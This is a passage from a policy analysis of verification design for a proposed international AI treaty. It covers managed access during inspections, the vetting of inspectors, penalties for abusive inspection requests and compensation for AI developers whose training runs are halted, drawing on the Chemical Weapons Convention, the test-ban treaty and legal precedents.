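Any of these limits requires governments to agree on a number. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to do so in the early 1960s, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union suspected the inspectors would be spies.

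In 1960, the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year. In December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three, apparently believing that the United States would accept. The Americans asked for eight to ten and later came down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three. In August 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance. The treaty allowed underground tests and provided for no inspections.

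The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered less than the dispute suggests. Suppose a country had 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a nuclear test, and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of including the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Either number would be useful only if intelligence could narrow down the choice. The quality of that intelligence and what inspectors could do on arrival mattered at least as much as the number of inspections.

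AI negotiators could easily repeat this argument, with one side fearing secret training and the other fearing espionage and lost time. Negotiating visits and halts separately would give them more to trade. A country with large AI companies could accept frequent inspections in return for a low limit on halted hours, while a suspicious country would get more inspections but give up some power to interrupt work.

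They would also have to decide who could change the figure later. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, raising the limit of 20 takes a consensus, so either founder could block an increase. Under the companion text, a majority could raise it at any time, including during a campaign against one country. A limit on halted hours would protect that country only if the treaty required its consent, or a formal amendment, to raise the limit.

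## Protecting the inspected company's secrets during the freeze

Even if the hours of halted training are capped, a rival can still learn a company's secrets from an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk through managed access, which protects secrets unrelated to the inspection but also imposes duties on both sides.

### How managed access works

The negotiation begins before the inspectors enter the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected state first briefs the inspectors and can point out equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspected violation. The inspectors then write a plan listing the places they want to see. The two sides negotiate how much access the inspectors get to each place, what they may sample and what information the site will provide. The inspected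 state can propose changes at any stage.

To protect a secret, the inspected state can:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment, displays or stores
- log off computers
- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present
- have inspectors pick a set number of rooms or buildings at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

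A state that takes any of these measures, such as covering a machine or closing a room, must make every reasonable effort to show that it is not using the machine or room for the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. It may limit access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

The inspectors should start with the least intrusive procedure they consider acceptable and go further only if necessary. They may collect only facts that bear on the suspicion, and they cannot keep material that proves irrelevant.

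The inspectors and the inspected state may still disagree. When the treaty was in draft, Greco (1991) pointed out in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that negotiators had not settled who would decide such disputes. According to Tucker, the inspected state needs the team's agreement to use a managed-access technique, but inspectors cannot force open a locked door. Their main remedy is the final report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and a violator may well prefer a critical report to having the violation discovered.

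### What random choice and filtered results can miss

In the invented case from Tucker's workshop, the hosts let inspectors into only five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by random number. All five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area, but the escorts refuse to open it because nobody drew its number. If one of the 15 rooms hides a violation, this method has a one-in-three chance of finding it. Several participants thought the inspectors should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms.

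Random choice works best when the spaces look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers, so it may suit data centres, which contain many racks of identical machines. If 10% of the racks were doing prohibited work, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were, the chance would fall to 26%, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 racks to raise it to 95%. At a site with 480,000 chips, that 1% would be 4,800 chips. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise prohibited work when they examine the right rack.

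Chemical inspectors face a similar problem with filtered results. The OPCW uses software that hides part of each chemical analysis to protect business secrets. At its strictest setting, the software shows only whether a banned chemical is present, so the chemist cannot tell whether the match is exact, or even whether the machine is working. Tucker's workshop report suggests running the full analysis in front of the hosts instead.

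AI inspectors would have the same difficulty if they received only a yes or no from a program that searched a company's code. They could first test the program on files they had prepared themselves. This would show that the program worked, but not that the company had given it all the relevant code.

### The observer from the requesting state

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team, but Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets the requesting state send an observer from its own country or a third country. The inspected state should accept the observer "as a rule", and other governments may find a recorded refusal suspicious.

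An admitted observer sees only the parts of the site that the hosts choose to show, but the inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings throughout, and the observer may contact the requesting state's embassy at any time. A rival government could therefore learn about rooms its observer never entered. Tucker notes that observers also do not have the same duty as inspectors to protect confidential information.

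In one British trial inspection, the person playing the observer had an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused them of concealing essential information. The workshop report concluded that an observer needs enough access to confirm that the inspectors did a thorough and professional job. This was only an exercise, but it suggests that a host can suffer politically if it protects its secrets too crudely.

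The requesting state can use observers to give inspectors confidential intelligence, which it could not do if observers were excluded altogether. An AI treaty could let observers pass on this intelligence, see where inspectors asked to go, and see whether the hosts let them in. Observers would not receive findings about code, training methods or chip use until the treaty organisation had removed unrelated secrets. Under this arrangement, the requesting state could judge whether the inspection was fair, but would find it harder to check the inspectors' technical conclusions.

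The written reports need similar protection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can point out confidential information in the draft final report. The requesting state receives a preliminary report much sooner, because the team must submit it within 72 hours of returning to its headquarters. An AI treaty should let the inspected state mark its secrets before either report reaches a rival government.

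### What the trial inspections found

Britain tested these methods before the convention was complete. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, reports that the Ministry of Defence had finished six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years. The ministry wanted to know whether it could demonstrate compliance and still protect national security. Greco describes four British trials that used random selection at military sites. Britain concluded from them that inspectors could work effectively even where the host stored nuclear weapons.

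John Walker, a British official, told Tucker's workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access if the hosts prepared carefully. He advised hosts to be as open as possible about everything that wasn't sensitive, because openness builds credibility. But in some trials, inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful and felt that the hosts were steering them.

These results are encouraging, but governments were testing a system they hoped to make work, and a real rival would have more reason to look for secrets. The teams were also small, with about ten people compared with 30 in the workshop's scenario. Language was also a problem in a trial in Brazil, where some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard.

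The trials are weaker evidence about how much an inspection disrupts work. At one commercial chemical plant, inspectors arrived during a change of shift and could not search all of the dozens of vehicles leaving. They concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums, which spared most employees a delay but left gaps in the search. The workshop report recommends that hosts suggest routes and times that interrupt production as little as possible.

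A host can also disrupt an inspection. In the workshop's scenario, the inspected state sends home every worker except the manager, and the inspectors lose time because nobody can find the keys to several buildings. If an AI company sent its engineers home, its logs would be much harder to interpret. A freeze duty should therefore require the people who run the cluster to remain available even if their chips are idle.

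### What chemical and drug companies feared

Chemical companies worried most about their research laboratories and pilot plants, where they develop new processes. According to Greco, the main Western industry associations supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in principle but insisted that it protect business secrets. Their representatives met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva, which helped both sides find workable rules.

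The US Chemical Manufacturers Association took the same approach and urged the Senate to ratify the convention in 1997. It also had a commercial motive, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that do not join. AI companies could have a similar reason to accept inspections under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which generally denies AI chips to countries outside it.

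American drug companies were more hostile to a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but has no routine inspections. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits to plants that nobody suspected, though it was less opposed to inspections based on specific evidence. Companies feared losing valuable microbes and production methods, and thought a visit might make an innocent plant look guilty. The US government rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would endanger national security and business secrets without doing much to expose violators.

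Supporters replied that the draft allowed managed access and that drug companies already let in government safety inspectors. Greco had made a similar point about chemical plants, which health and environmental authorities monitored closely in many industrialised countries. This is only a partial answer, because domestic safety inspectors do not report to a competitor's government.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is a better comparison. Greco found few allegations of misconduct by its staff, none very significant, and warned that too much secrecy could weaken confidence in a treaty. But nuclear inspectors mostly account for a few radioactive materials, which they can often do without learning much about a company's methods.

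The chemical and drug industries also took different positions for a technical reason. A chemist can test for a known nerve agent without learning how a factory makes its other products, but a sample of a drug company's microbes may let a competitor grow them. AI companies are in a similar position to drug companies, because the weights, code and logs that could prove their innocence are also what a competitor would most want.

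### Which secrets an AI company must protect

Inspectors need different information about each type of secret:

| Secret | What inspectors need to establish | Main protection | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether they came from the declared training run | Test them on site and let no copy leave | A copy, if someone defeats the site's security |
| Training methods | Whether the code and logs match the declared work | Let only a few specialists read them | Ideas that the specialists remember |
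| Customer data | Whether chips are serving customers or training a model | Examine the amount and timing of traffic, not its contents | The number of customers and when they are active |

The weights may be the most valuable of these, but they are easier to protect from an honest inspector because nobody can memorise them. Greco describes a draft classification system with a category for information that must never leave the inspected site. An AI treaty could use the same category for weights and customer data.

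Training methods are harder to protect because a specialist can remember a useful idea without copying a file. If the idea reached a competitor, compensating the company later would not undo the leak. One option is to let a single specialist read the most sensitive code and answer the team's questions about it, much as chemical inspectors could stand at the door of a pilot plant while one colleague walks through. The rest of the team would depend heavily on the specialist's judgement.

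### Who should join the team

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on inspectors' nationality would not be enough for AI, because a French inspector might have worked for an American AI company a year earlier or own shares in one. The treaty should exclude anyone who recently worked for a competitor, has a consulting contract with one or has a financial interest in one, wherever that competitor is based. Inspectors should remain bound to secrecy after they leave, as inspectors were under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and should wait before joining a competitor.

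These rules would exclude many of the people best able to recognise a disguised training run. The treaty organisation would need permanent staff with those skills, including computer forensics. The OPCW did not recruit computer forensics experts at the time of Tucker's workshop.

The inspection article in the draft by Scher and colleagues has no nationality rule, so the officials who search people leaving the site before inspectors enter could even come from the requesting state. The inspectors must protect sensitive information and send the Executive Council only what is relevant. But the technical body's duty to share everything with the United States and China also covers inspection results. Unless drafters add an exception for business secrets, inspectors will have to keep them out of anything they send to that body.

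### Approval of inspectors by both sides

Scher and colleagues require both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors. This lets the inspected state reject an inspector with ties to a competitor, and the requesting state reject one it considers too sympathetic to the inspected state. It could also delay the inspection, because their inspection article does not explain what happens if the two states cannot agree on a team. The 24-hour deadline for access does little to prevent this delay if the inspected state can still reject the inspectors who arrive.

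The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* avoid most of this delay. Member states receive the inspectors' names in advance, and each inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within 30 days. A state can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. If a state rejects so many people that inspections become difficult, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council.

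The lists of approved inspectors in the draft by Scher and colleagues could work the same way if the treaty added these deadlines. Letting both sides veto inspectors would still shrink the pool. If a list had 60 names and each side independently rejected 40% of them, about 22 would remain, too few for the team of 30 in Tucker's scenario. If only the inspected state could object, 36 would remain.

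If the chips keep running until the inspectors arrive, a violator can gain time by rejecting proposed inspectors. If the chips must stop when the inspection is requested, the requesting state can prolong the halt in the same way, at the developer's expense. A simple solution is to remove the requesting state's veto and ban late objections by the inspected state. The requesting state could still send an observer to check that the inspectors were fair.

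### Ending the halt early

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state the right and the obligation to demonstrate its compliance. During a freeze, an innocent company could use that right to get its chips running again. The freeze could end as soon as inspectors had confirmed a short list of facts, such as that the training run matched the one in the treaty's register, that it was within the permitted size, and that the logs accounted for nearly all the site's computing. The rest of the inspection could continue while the chips ran.

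If a company at the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example could prove its case within 24 hours instead of 84, the halt would cost $46 million instead of $161 million. Inspectors could also release the chips in stages. If they cleared a quarter of the chips every 12 hours, the average chip would stand idle for 30 hours and the halt would cost about $58 million. They would have to isolate each cleared section from the rest of the site so that a violator could not move prohibited work into it. Staged release would help less if a single run needed the whole cluster.

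Preparation would make early proof more likely. Some declared chemical sites have agreements that set out in advance where inspectors can go, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors unimpeded access within those boundaries. Greco reports that the chemical industry strongly supported such agreements, although negotiating one for each plant was expensive. There are far fewer of the largest AI data centres, so the expense would be easier to justify. If standing read-only inspectors already had copies of the logs, the team could start checking them immediately.

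A halt also weakens managed access. When every idle hour is expensive, a company has a strong reason to show inspectors more than they need to see, and a rival could obtain secrets because the company could not afford to prolong the halt to defend them. Chemical plants face less of this pressure because they can keep working while the two sides argue over access.

To reduce the pressure, the treaty could list approved alternative tests, such as repeating part of a run on the company's own machines. Once the company offered one of these tests, the inspectors could not pause the time limit on the halt by asking to see more. The inspectors and the company could keep negotiating over the remaining records after the chips restarted.

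## Making an abusive requester pay

Screening, time limits and managed access reduce what a rival can gain from a false request, but some false requests will still succeed. The treaty therefore has to specify whether the requesting state pays and whether the company whose chips sat idle is compensated. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one sentence on payment by the requesting state and nothing on compensation for an inspected company.

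### What the chemical treaty leaves open

Under paragraph 22 of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council must review after an inspection whether the right to request it was abused. If the council finds abuse, under paragraph 23 it "shall examine whether the requesting State Party should bear any of the financial implications". The council must therefore consider charging the requesting state but is not required to do so.

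The article does not define abuse. Under paragraph 9, members must refrain from "unfounded" requests and take care to avoid abuse, but the paragraph does not explain how the two differ. Council members could disagree over whether abuse means only lying, or also includes acting on weak evidence or using good evidence for commercial advantage.

The article doesn't set a penalty either. "Financial implications" most naturally means the cost of the inspection, such as travel, wages and laboratory work. A lawyer might argue that the phrase also covers losses at the inspected site, but the article mentions no payment to a company. For AI, those losses could be far larger than the cost of the inspection. Suppose an inspection costs $2 million, an invented figure, and halts a one-gigawatt site for 84 hours, which would cost the developer $161 million by the earlier estimate. A requesting state that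 paid the whole inspection bill would pay about an eightieth of what the developer lost.

The council can also recommend action to the Conference, the assembly of all members. Under Article XII, the Conference can restrict the rights of a member that fails to correct a breach. But an abusive request is over by the time the council reviews it, so it is unclear what the requesting state would have to correct.

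A finding of abuse would also be hard to obtain. The council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41 (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Fourteen members can therefore prevent a finding by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The requesting and inspected states cannot vote on whether to stop an inspection, but the paragraphs on the later review contain no such bar and give both states a right to take part. In the scenario from Tucker's workshop, the United States and its ten allies on the council would need only three more members to block a finding against the United States.

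Trapp, who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, describes judging compliance as a political process. In the treaty's early years, the organisation avoided calling members non-compliant when they missed administrative duties, because it did not want to create animosity. The council later became polarised over chemical attacks in Syria and in Salisbury, England. These cases concern violations rather than false accusations, but a council that struggles to agree on who used chemical weapons would probably also struggle to agree that a major power had lied.

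### The test-ban treaty's penalties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is more specific. Under paragraph 67 of its Article IV, which the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reproduces, the measures its Executive Council can take against a frivolous or abusive request include:

- making the requesting state pay for the staff's preparations
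- suspending its right to request inspections
- suspending its right to serve on the council

The council decides how long a suspension lasts. According to the US commentary *Article IV*, it can impose these measures without asking the Conference, which normally meets only once a year.

However, paragraph 67 applies only if the council refuses an inspection because the request is frivolous or abusive, or if the inspection ends early for the same reason. Suppose a state invents evidence convincing enough to win the necessary 30 votes, and the inspectors finish their work before anyone discovers the lie. The council can still find abuse when it reviews their report, but must then rely on the treaty's general powers. The council can ask the state to put matters right, and the Conference can suspend the state's rights if the state fails to do so in time. A state whose lie goes undetected until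 after the inspection therefore faces a less definite penalty than one whose request fails at once.

A state may avoid a penalty even if its request fails. An inspection can fall short of the 30 votes it needs because members abstain, and an abstention doesn't mean that a member considers the request abusive. The council would presumably need to decide separately whether the request was abusive. If it treated this as a matter of substance, at least 34 of its 51 members would have to agree that it was.

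The financial penalty is small because it covers only the staff's preparations. Suspending the right to make requests is more promising for an AI treaty, since a state that lost it would be less able to check on its rivals, but an ally could still file requests on its behalf. Suspending a council seat would work badly under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because if the council had only its two founding members, suspending one would leave the other in sole charge.

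No council has used these penalties. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its second annex ratify it, according to the text published by the CTBTO.

### Telling abuse from honest error

A definition of abuse has to distinguish a state that lied from one that was merely wrong. American courts face a similar problem when a company sues a competitor to harass it. US antitrust law generally gives companies immunity for asking courts or the government for help, but not for "sham" lawsuits, which the Supreme Court defined in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993).

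The case involved a resort hotel in Palm Springs, California, that rented videodiscs of films to its guests. Columbia and seven other studios sued the owners for infringing their copyright. Columbia also licensed films to a cable service for hotel rooms, so the hotel was a competitor. The studios lost the copyright case, and the owners claimed the lawsuit had been a sham meant to suppress competition.

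The Court set a two-part test. First, the lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to succeed. Only then may a court ask whether the company was trying to harm a competitor through the legal process itself rather than through its outcome. The Court warned judges not to conclude that a lawsuit was unreasonable just because it failed. The studios' lawsuit was not baseless, because courts elsewhere had ruled for copyright owners in similar cases, so the studios' opponents could not demand evidence of their motives.

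Applied to inspection requests, the test gives these results:

| Evidence when the state made its request | Main purpose | Result under the US test |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To settle a doubt | No abuse |
| Reasonable | To delay a competitor | No abuse |
| Baseless | To settle a doubt | A careless mistake, but no abuse |
| Baseless | To delay a competitor | Abuse |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, because either an unfounded request or an improper purpose is enough to break its rules. The American approach suits AI better because requests between the United States and China would often have mixed motives, and a real violation is dangerous whatever the accuser's motives.

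Justice Stevens agreed with the result in the Columbia case but thought the test too generous. He argued that a lawsuit might be unreasonable even if it had a chance of winning something insignificant. Under a freeze duty, a rival with good evidence that a developer filed a form late might use it to demand a halt that costs $161 million. The test should therefore be whether the evidence supported an allegation serious enough to justify a halt.

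### Why secret intelligence complicates the test

The two sides in the Columbia case agreed on the facts, so the judges only had to decide whether the studios' legal argument was reasonable. But a state that requests an inspection may be relying on an intercepted call or an agent inside the accused company, and defending the request could expose that source.

If the state refuses to reveal its source, the council cannot tell whether the source needs protection or never existed. Treating the refusal as proof of abuse would punish honest states for protecting their agents, but accepting it as a defence would let dishonest states escape punishment by claiming to have a secret source.

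A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring the requesting state to submit its evidence to a small confidential panel when it asks for a halt. If the evidence is too sensitive to share, the state could instead submit a digital fingerprint of the file, so that it could not add a better reason later. If inspectors found nothing, the panwould open the file and judge the request only on its contents. A state that still refused to disclose the file, perhaps to protect an intelligence agent, could pay a known price for the halt without a formal finding of bad faith.

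The state's purpose would still be hard to prove, because few governments write down that they want to delay a competitor. The panel would have to infer it from circumstances, such as a request made just before a product launch or a refusal to withdraw an accusation after a full explanation. Repeated accusations are also useful evidence. The Supreme Court has described "a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims" as a sign of abuse, and a panel could look for a similar pattern among allies that take turns accusing the same site.

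A workable definition might therefore cover two cases. A request would be abusive if no reasonable state with the same information would have suspected a serious violation and the requesting state mainly wanted to delay a competitor or learn its secrets. It would also be abusive if the requesting state knew that important evidence it submitted was false, since that could not be an honest mistake.

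This definition would clear a state that another government or a company had tricked with planted evidence. That is fair to the state, but the halted developer would lose just as much as if the state had lied, and would receive nothing if compensation depended on proof of abuse.

### How courts deal with mistaken emergency orders

A judge sometimes has to stop a business from selling a product, or let a competitor search its offices, before hearing the full case. Legal systems commonly make the applicant bear some of the risk that the order will turn out to be wrong, and many courts compensate the business without proof that the applicant acted in bad faith.

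In the United States, Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally requires an applicant for a preliminary injunction to provide security. The judge sets the amount, which is meant to cover the restrained party's losses if the court later finds that the restraint was wrongful. That party can usually recover no more than the security, so if the judge sets it too low, the party bears the rest of the loss. The rule exempts the federal government, which makes it an awkward precedent for a treaty under which every applicant would be a government.

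The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers a situation closer to a freeze. In extraordinary circumstances, it allows a US court to seize property without warning to stop a stolen trade secret from spreading. The applicant must provide security, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the applicant for lost profits and, if the applicant acted in bad faith, for punitive damages.

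English courts can issue search orders, which require a business to let the other side's representatives look for evidence before anyone can destroy it. The applicant normally gives the court an undertaking in damages, a promise to compensate the business if the court later decides the order caused a loss for which the applicant should pay. Because the promise is worth little if the applicant has no money, the court can also demand a payment or bank guarantee to back it.

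European Union law gives courts more discretion. *Compensating wrongly restrained defendants in pharmaceutical patent cases*, by Fixler, Cotter and Blaikie, quotes Article 9(7) of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. This rule lets courts order "appropriate compensation" when they revoke an emergency order, when the order lapses because of something the applicant did or failed to do, or when they later find no infringement. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has twice explained what "appropriate" means.

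The CJEU's earlier ruling, *Bayer v Richter Gedeon* (2019), concerned an injunction that the drug company Bayer had obtained in Hungary against two competitors, Richter and Exeltis. Wolters Kluwer's *Launch at risk* recounts that the Hungarian patent office revoked Bayer's patent some months later. Once the revocation was final, the competitors sued for their losses. The CJEU held that losing the patent did not automatically make the injunction unjustified. It also allowed national law to deny compensation to a business that had failed to limit its own loss, provided that the national court could weigh all the objective circumstances.

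Comparative Patent Remedies' *Bayer v Richter worst CJEU decision ever* (2019) called the judgment "very problematic", though it conceded that its title was perhaps harsh. An obvious objection to the judgment is that a company may have to bear the cost of an order based on a patent that should never have been granted.

The later case, *Mylan* (C-473/22), came from Finland, where an applicant must pay for an unjustified order even if it acted carefully and in good faith. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the Finnish Market Court asked whether this strict liability was compatible with Article 9(7). The CJEU ruled in January 2024 that it was, as long as the court could adjust the damages to the circumstances, including the injured party's own part in causing the loss.

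EU countries can therefore choose either approach, and some have not settled on one. Taylor Wessing's *National perspectives on the CJEU Bayer decision* reports that Belgian courts disagree about when an applicant who was not at fault should pay. Czech applicants must deposit a guarantee before they get an order, but the amount is only 50,000 koruna (about €2,000) unless the law or the court sets another. A deposit that small may deter an individual from making a frivolous request, but it would not deter a government or an AI company.

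The two CJEU rulings suggest a rule that a treaty could adopt. A developer should not have to prove that the requester acted in bad faith to receive compensation, but it should receive less if it made its own loss worse, for example by delaying the inspectors' entry or by not moving its chips to permitted work when it could have.

However, a treaty cannot copy the courts' approach completely. A company that seeks an injunction usually wants a private benefit, so it is fair to make it carry the risk. A state that reports a suspected violation may be acting for the safety of every member, so it is less obvious that it should pay the whole cost of an honest mistake.

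### What American law offers a company that loses secrets

The United States already has a law on compensation for chemical weapons inspections, although it is mainly about stolen secrets. Under 22 U.S.C. § 6713, a company can sue the US government if an OPCW inspector or a US official takes its property without compensation or otherwise wrongs it. The government cannot claim sovereign immunity, which often protects states from lawsuits.

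A company that claims a taking must first give a year's notice, during which the government pursues diplomatic and other remedies. The company must then present enough evidence that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took confidential information without authorisation. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim. The court considers the value of the information and whether the same technology has appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The second factor helps the company, which would rarely catch an inspector in the act but might notice a competitor suddenly using its process.

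After paying, the US government tries to recover the money abroad. The law provides for these sanctions:

| Target | When sanctions apply | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector or OPCW official from abroad | A court has held the United States liable for that person's actions | Ten years |
| A foreign person or company | It knowingly helped or encouraged such an official to disclose US business secrets | Ten years |
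| A foreign government | The President finds persuasive information that it knowingly did the same | Five years |

The sanctions include bans on arms sales, controlled technology and American bank loans. The United States also blocks the assets of sanctioned people and companies to recover its money. It can suspend sanctions early if the target pays full compensation, and the President can waive sanctions on governments for national security reasons. The law also denies visas to people who trade in stolen business secrets, and to their spouses and young children.

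This arrangement spares the company from suing a foreign state or waiting for an international council to agree. But the company has to show that someone took or disclosed confidential information, so a claim for idle chips alone would probably fail. The sanctions also would not apply to a government that filed a false request and stopped a training run but learned nothing.

The law also depends on American power. The threat of losing access to US banks and technology might persuade many governments to pay, but a similar threat from a small country would do little to persuade the United States or China. A treaty that relied on each state to compensate its own companies would best protect those in rich and powerful countries.

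### Three ways to pay for a freeze

A treaty could require a deposit from the requesting state, impose a penalty after a finding of abuse, or create a common fund that pays for any halt in which inspectors find no violation.

A deposit works like the security for an injunction, because the requesting state pays it before the halt begins and nobody has to collect it from an unwilling government later. If the state forfeits the deposit whenever inspectors find nothing, nobody has to prove abuse either. In the earlier example of an abuser's calculation, the penalty had to exceed $450 million because the abuser would probably never pay it. A deposit of just over $50 million, the abuser's gain from a successful request, would remove the profit because the abuser would be certain to lose it. But a state that made an honest mistake would lose the same amount.

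A penalty after a finding of abuse spares honest states, but it is a weak deterrent when abuse is hard to prove. In the same example, the rival's expected gain was $45 million, so making it repay the developer's $161 million would deter it only if the chance of a finding were above 28%. If screening and a shorter halt cut the expected gain to $3 million, as in the combined example, a 2% chance would be enough.

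A common fund protects the developer most reliably, because it pays regardless of the requesting state's motives, but on its own it barely deters abuse. A state that contributed 20% of the fund would bear $32.2 million of a $161 million payment, less than the $50 million its companies might gain, and one that contributed 0.1% would bear only $161,000.

The fund could instead raise its money from AI companies, which would in effect be buying insurance against mistaken and malicious requests. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's cover falls short, already collect levies from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. At $4 per chip-hour, a one-gigawatt AI site uses about $16.8 billion of computing a year. A 0.1% levy on the computing at ten such sites would raise $168 million a year, enough for one 84-hour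 halt.

### The payments for one freeze

The table shows who would bear the $161 million cost of an 84-hour halt in which inspectors found no violation. It assumes a $50 million deposit and, if a panel finds abuse, a $50 million fine on top of compensation. It leaves out the cost of the inspection itself.

| Design | Honest mistake | Abuse that nobody can prove | Proven abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Requesting state pays $50 million and developer bears $111 million | Same as for an honest mistake | Same as for an honest mistake |
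| Penalty | Developer bears $161 million | Developer bears $161 million | Requesting state pays developer $161 million and a $50 million fine |
| Common fund | Fund pays $161 million | Fund pays $161 million | Fund pays $161 million |
| Fund that can recover its money | Fund pays $161 million | Fund pays $161 million | Requesting state repays the fund $161 million and pays a $50 million fine |

The last design combines a fund with a penalty and is the most promising of the four. The developer gets its money in every case, an honest state pays no more than its usual contribution, and a proven abuser pays for everything. Its weakness is that a state pays almost nothing if its abuse can't be proven. A modest deposit would help if the state lost it whenever the panel found the evidence baseless, even without proof of an improper purpose, which would also penalise carelessness.

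The fund should pay only for idle chips, at a price from a published index, minus the value of any work they did during the halt. Paying for lost sales or a delayed release would invite exaggerated claims, since nobody can observe what the developer would have earned. Even full compensation for idle chips would therefore leave the developer with the cost of the delay. The fund might pay slightly less than the full idle cost, perhaps 90%, so that the developer still had a reason to help inspectors finish quickly. In this example, the developer would then bear $16 million of the idle cost.

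An inspection may find nothing because a violator deleted its logs, and paying that violator $161 million from the fund would reward it for destroying evidence. An AI treaty could make payment depend on the inspectors' assessment of the access and cooperation they received, and on whether they could account for nearly all of the site's computing. If they could not, the fund could hold the money until the council had reviewed the case.

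### Who would decide and collect

The treaty organisation's staff could calculate the compensation, because it is mostly idle chip-hours multiplied by a published price. The fund could then pay the inspected state, as the treaty member, within weeks. The treaty should oblige that state to pass the money to the developer.

Deciding whether a request was abusive requires more independence. The Chemical Weapons Convention's council is too political for this, and under the consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, either founder could veto a finding against itself. A panel of five judges or arbitrators would be better. Treaty members could agree on candidates before any dispute arose, then exclude nationals of the two states involved. The panel should also exclude anyone who approved the halt, since they would be reluctant to conclude that they had relied on baseless evidence.

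Collecting the money would be the hardest part. The requesting state's deposit would cover some of it, and the organisation could add the rest to the state's annual contribution. Under the test-ban treaty, a member loses its vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. If an AI treaty copied this rule and counted penalties as contributions, a state that normally paid $20 million a year would lose its vote as soon as it failed to pay a $161 million bill.

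A major power might accept the loss of its vote rather than pay. The treaty should also suspend the state's right to request halts until it has paid. This penalty needs no court or sanctions, because the organisation's staff can decline to process the requests. They should still accept the state's requests for inspections that don't involve a halt, so that an unpaid bill doesn't prevent it from reporting a real violation.

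## Checking that the safeguards do not stop honest requests

A penalty large enough to deter a false accusation may also deter a true one. A state that suspects a hidden training run has to consider that inspectors may find nothing and a panel may then wrongly call its request abusive and penalize it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have often accused each other of violations but have never used a challenge inspection, which offers some evidence on what discourages honest requests.

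### The record since 1997

As far as public records show, no member had requested a challenge inspection by early December 2026. The latest official confirmation, OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), covers 1997 to July 2025. Nobody had requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's separate procedure for examining a place where someone may have used chemical weapons.

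The OPCW has kept its inspectors ready. In the year to mid-2025, it held a workshop on both procedures for 16 people and took 13 inspectors to Slovakia to practise with live chemical agents. Many members are less prepared. By the end of May 2025, 51 of 193 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. These gaps could delay an inspection, but they don't explain why nobody has asked for one.

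### Accusations that led to other measures

According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the United States accused Iran in 2000 of still producing chemical weapons and of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Iran denied it, and the United States never requested an inspection. Tucker notes that Cuba also accused the United States of violating the convention at its Guantánamo Bay base but did not request an inspection. In November 2026, Shorouk News described a CNN report in which seven unnamed American officials alleged that Iran had planned to attack Washington with chemical weapons and dirty bombs. Shorouk News mentioned no request for an inspection.

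Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but chemical attacks continued. The government was the main suspect, so nobody could expect it to ask for an investigation. The OPCW instead set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether attacks had happened, and in 2018 its members voted to create a team to identify the attackers.

In April 2018, a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. The United States, France and Britain responded by firing more than 100 missiles at three sites, including 76 at a research centre in Barzah. Greengarden argues that if the three governments knew enough about these buildings to bomb them, they knew enough to request an inspection.

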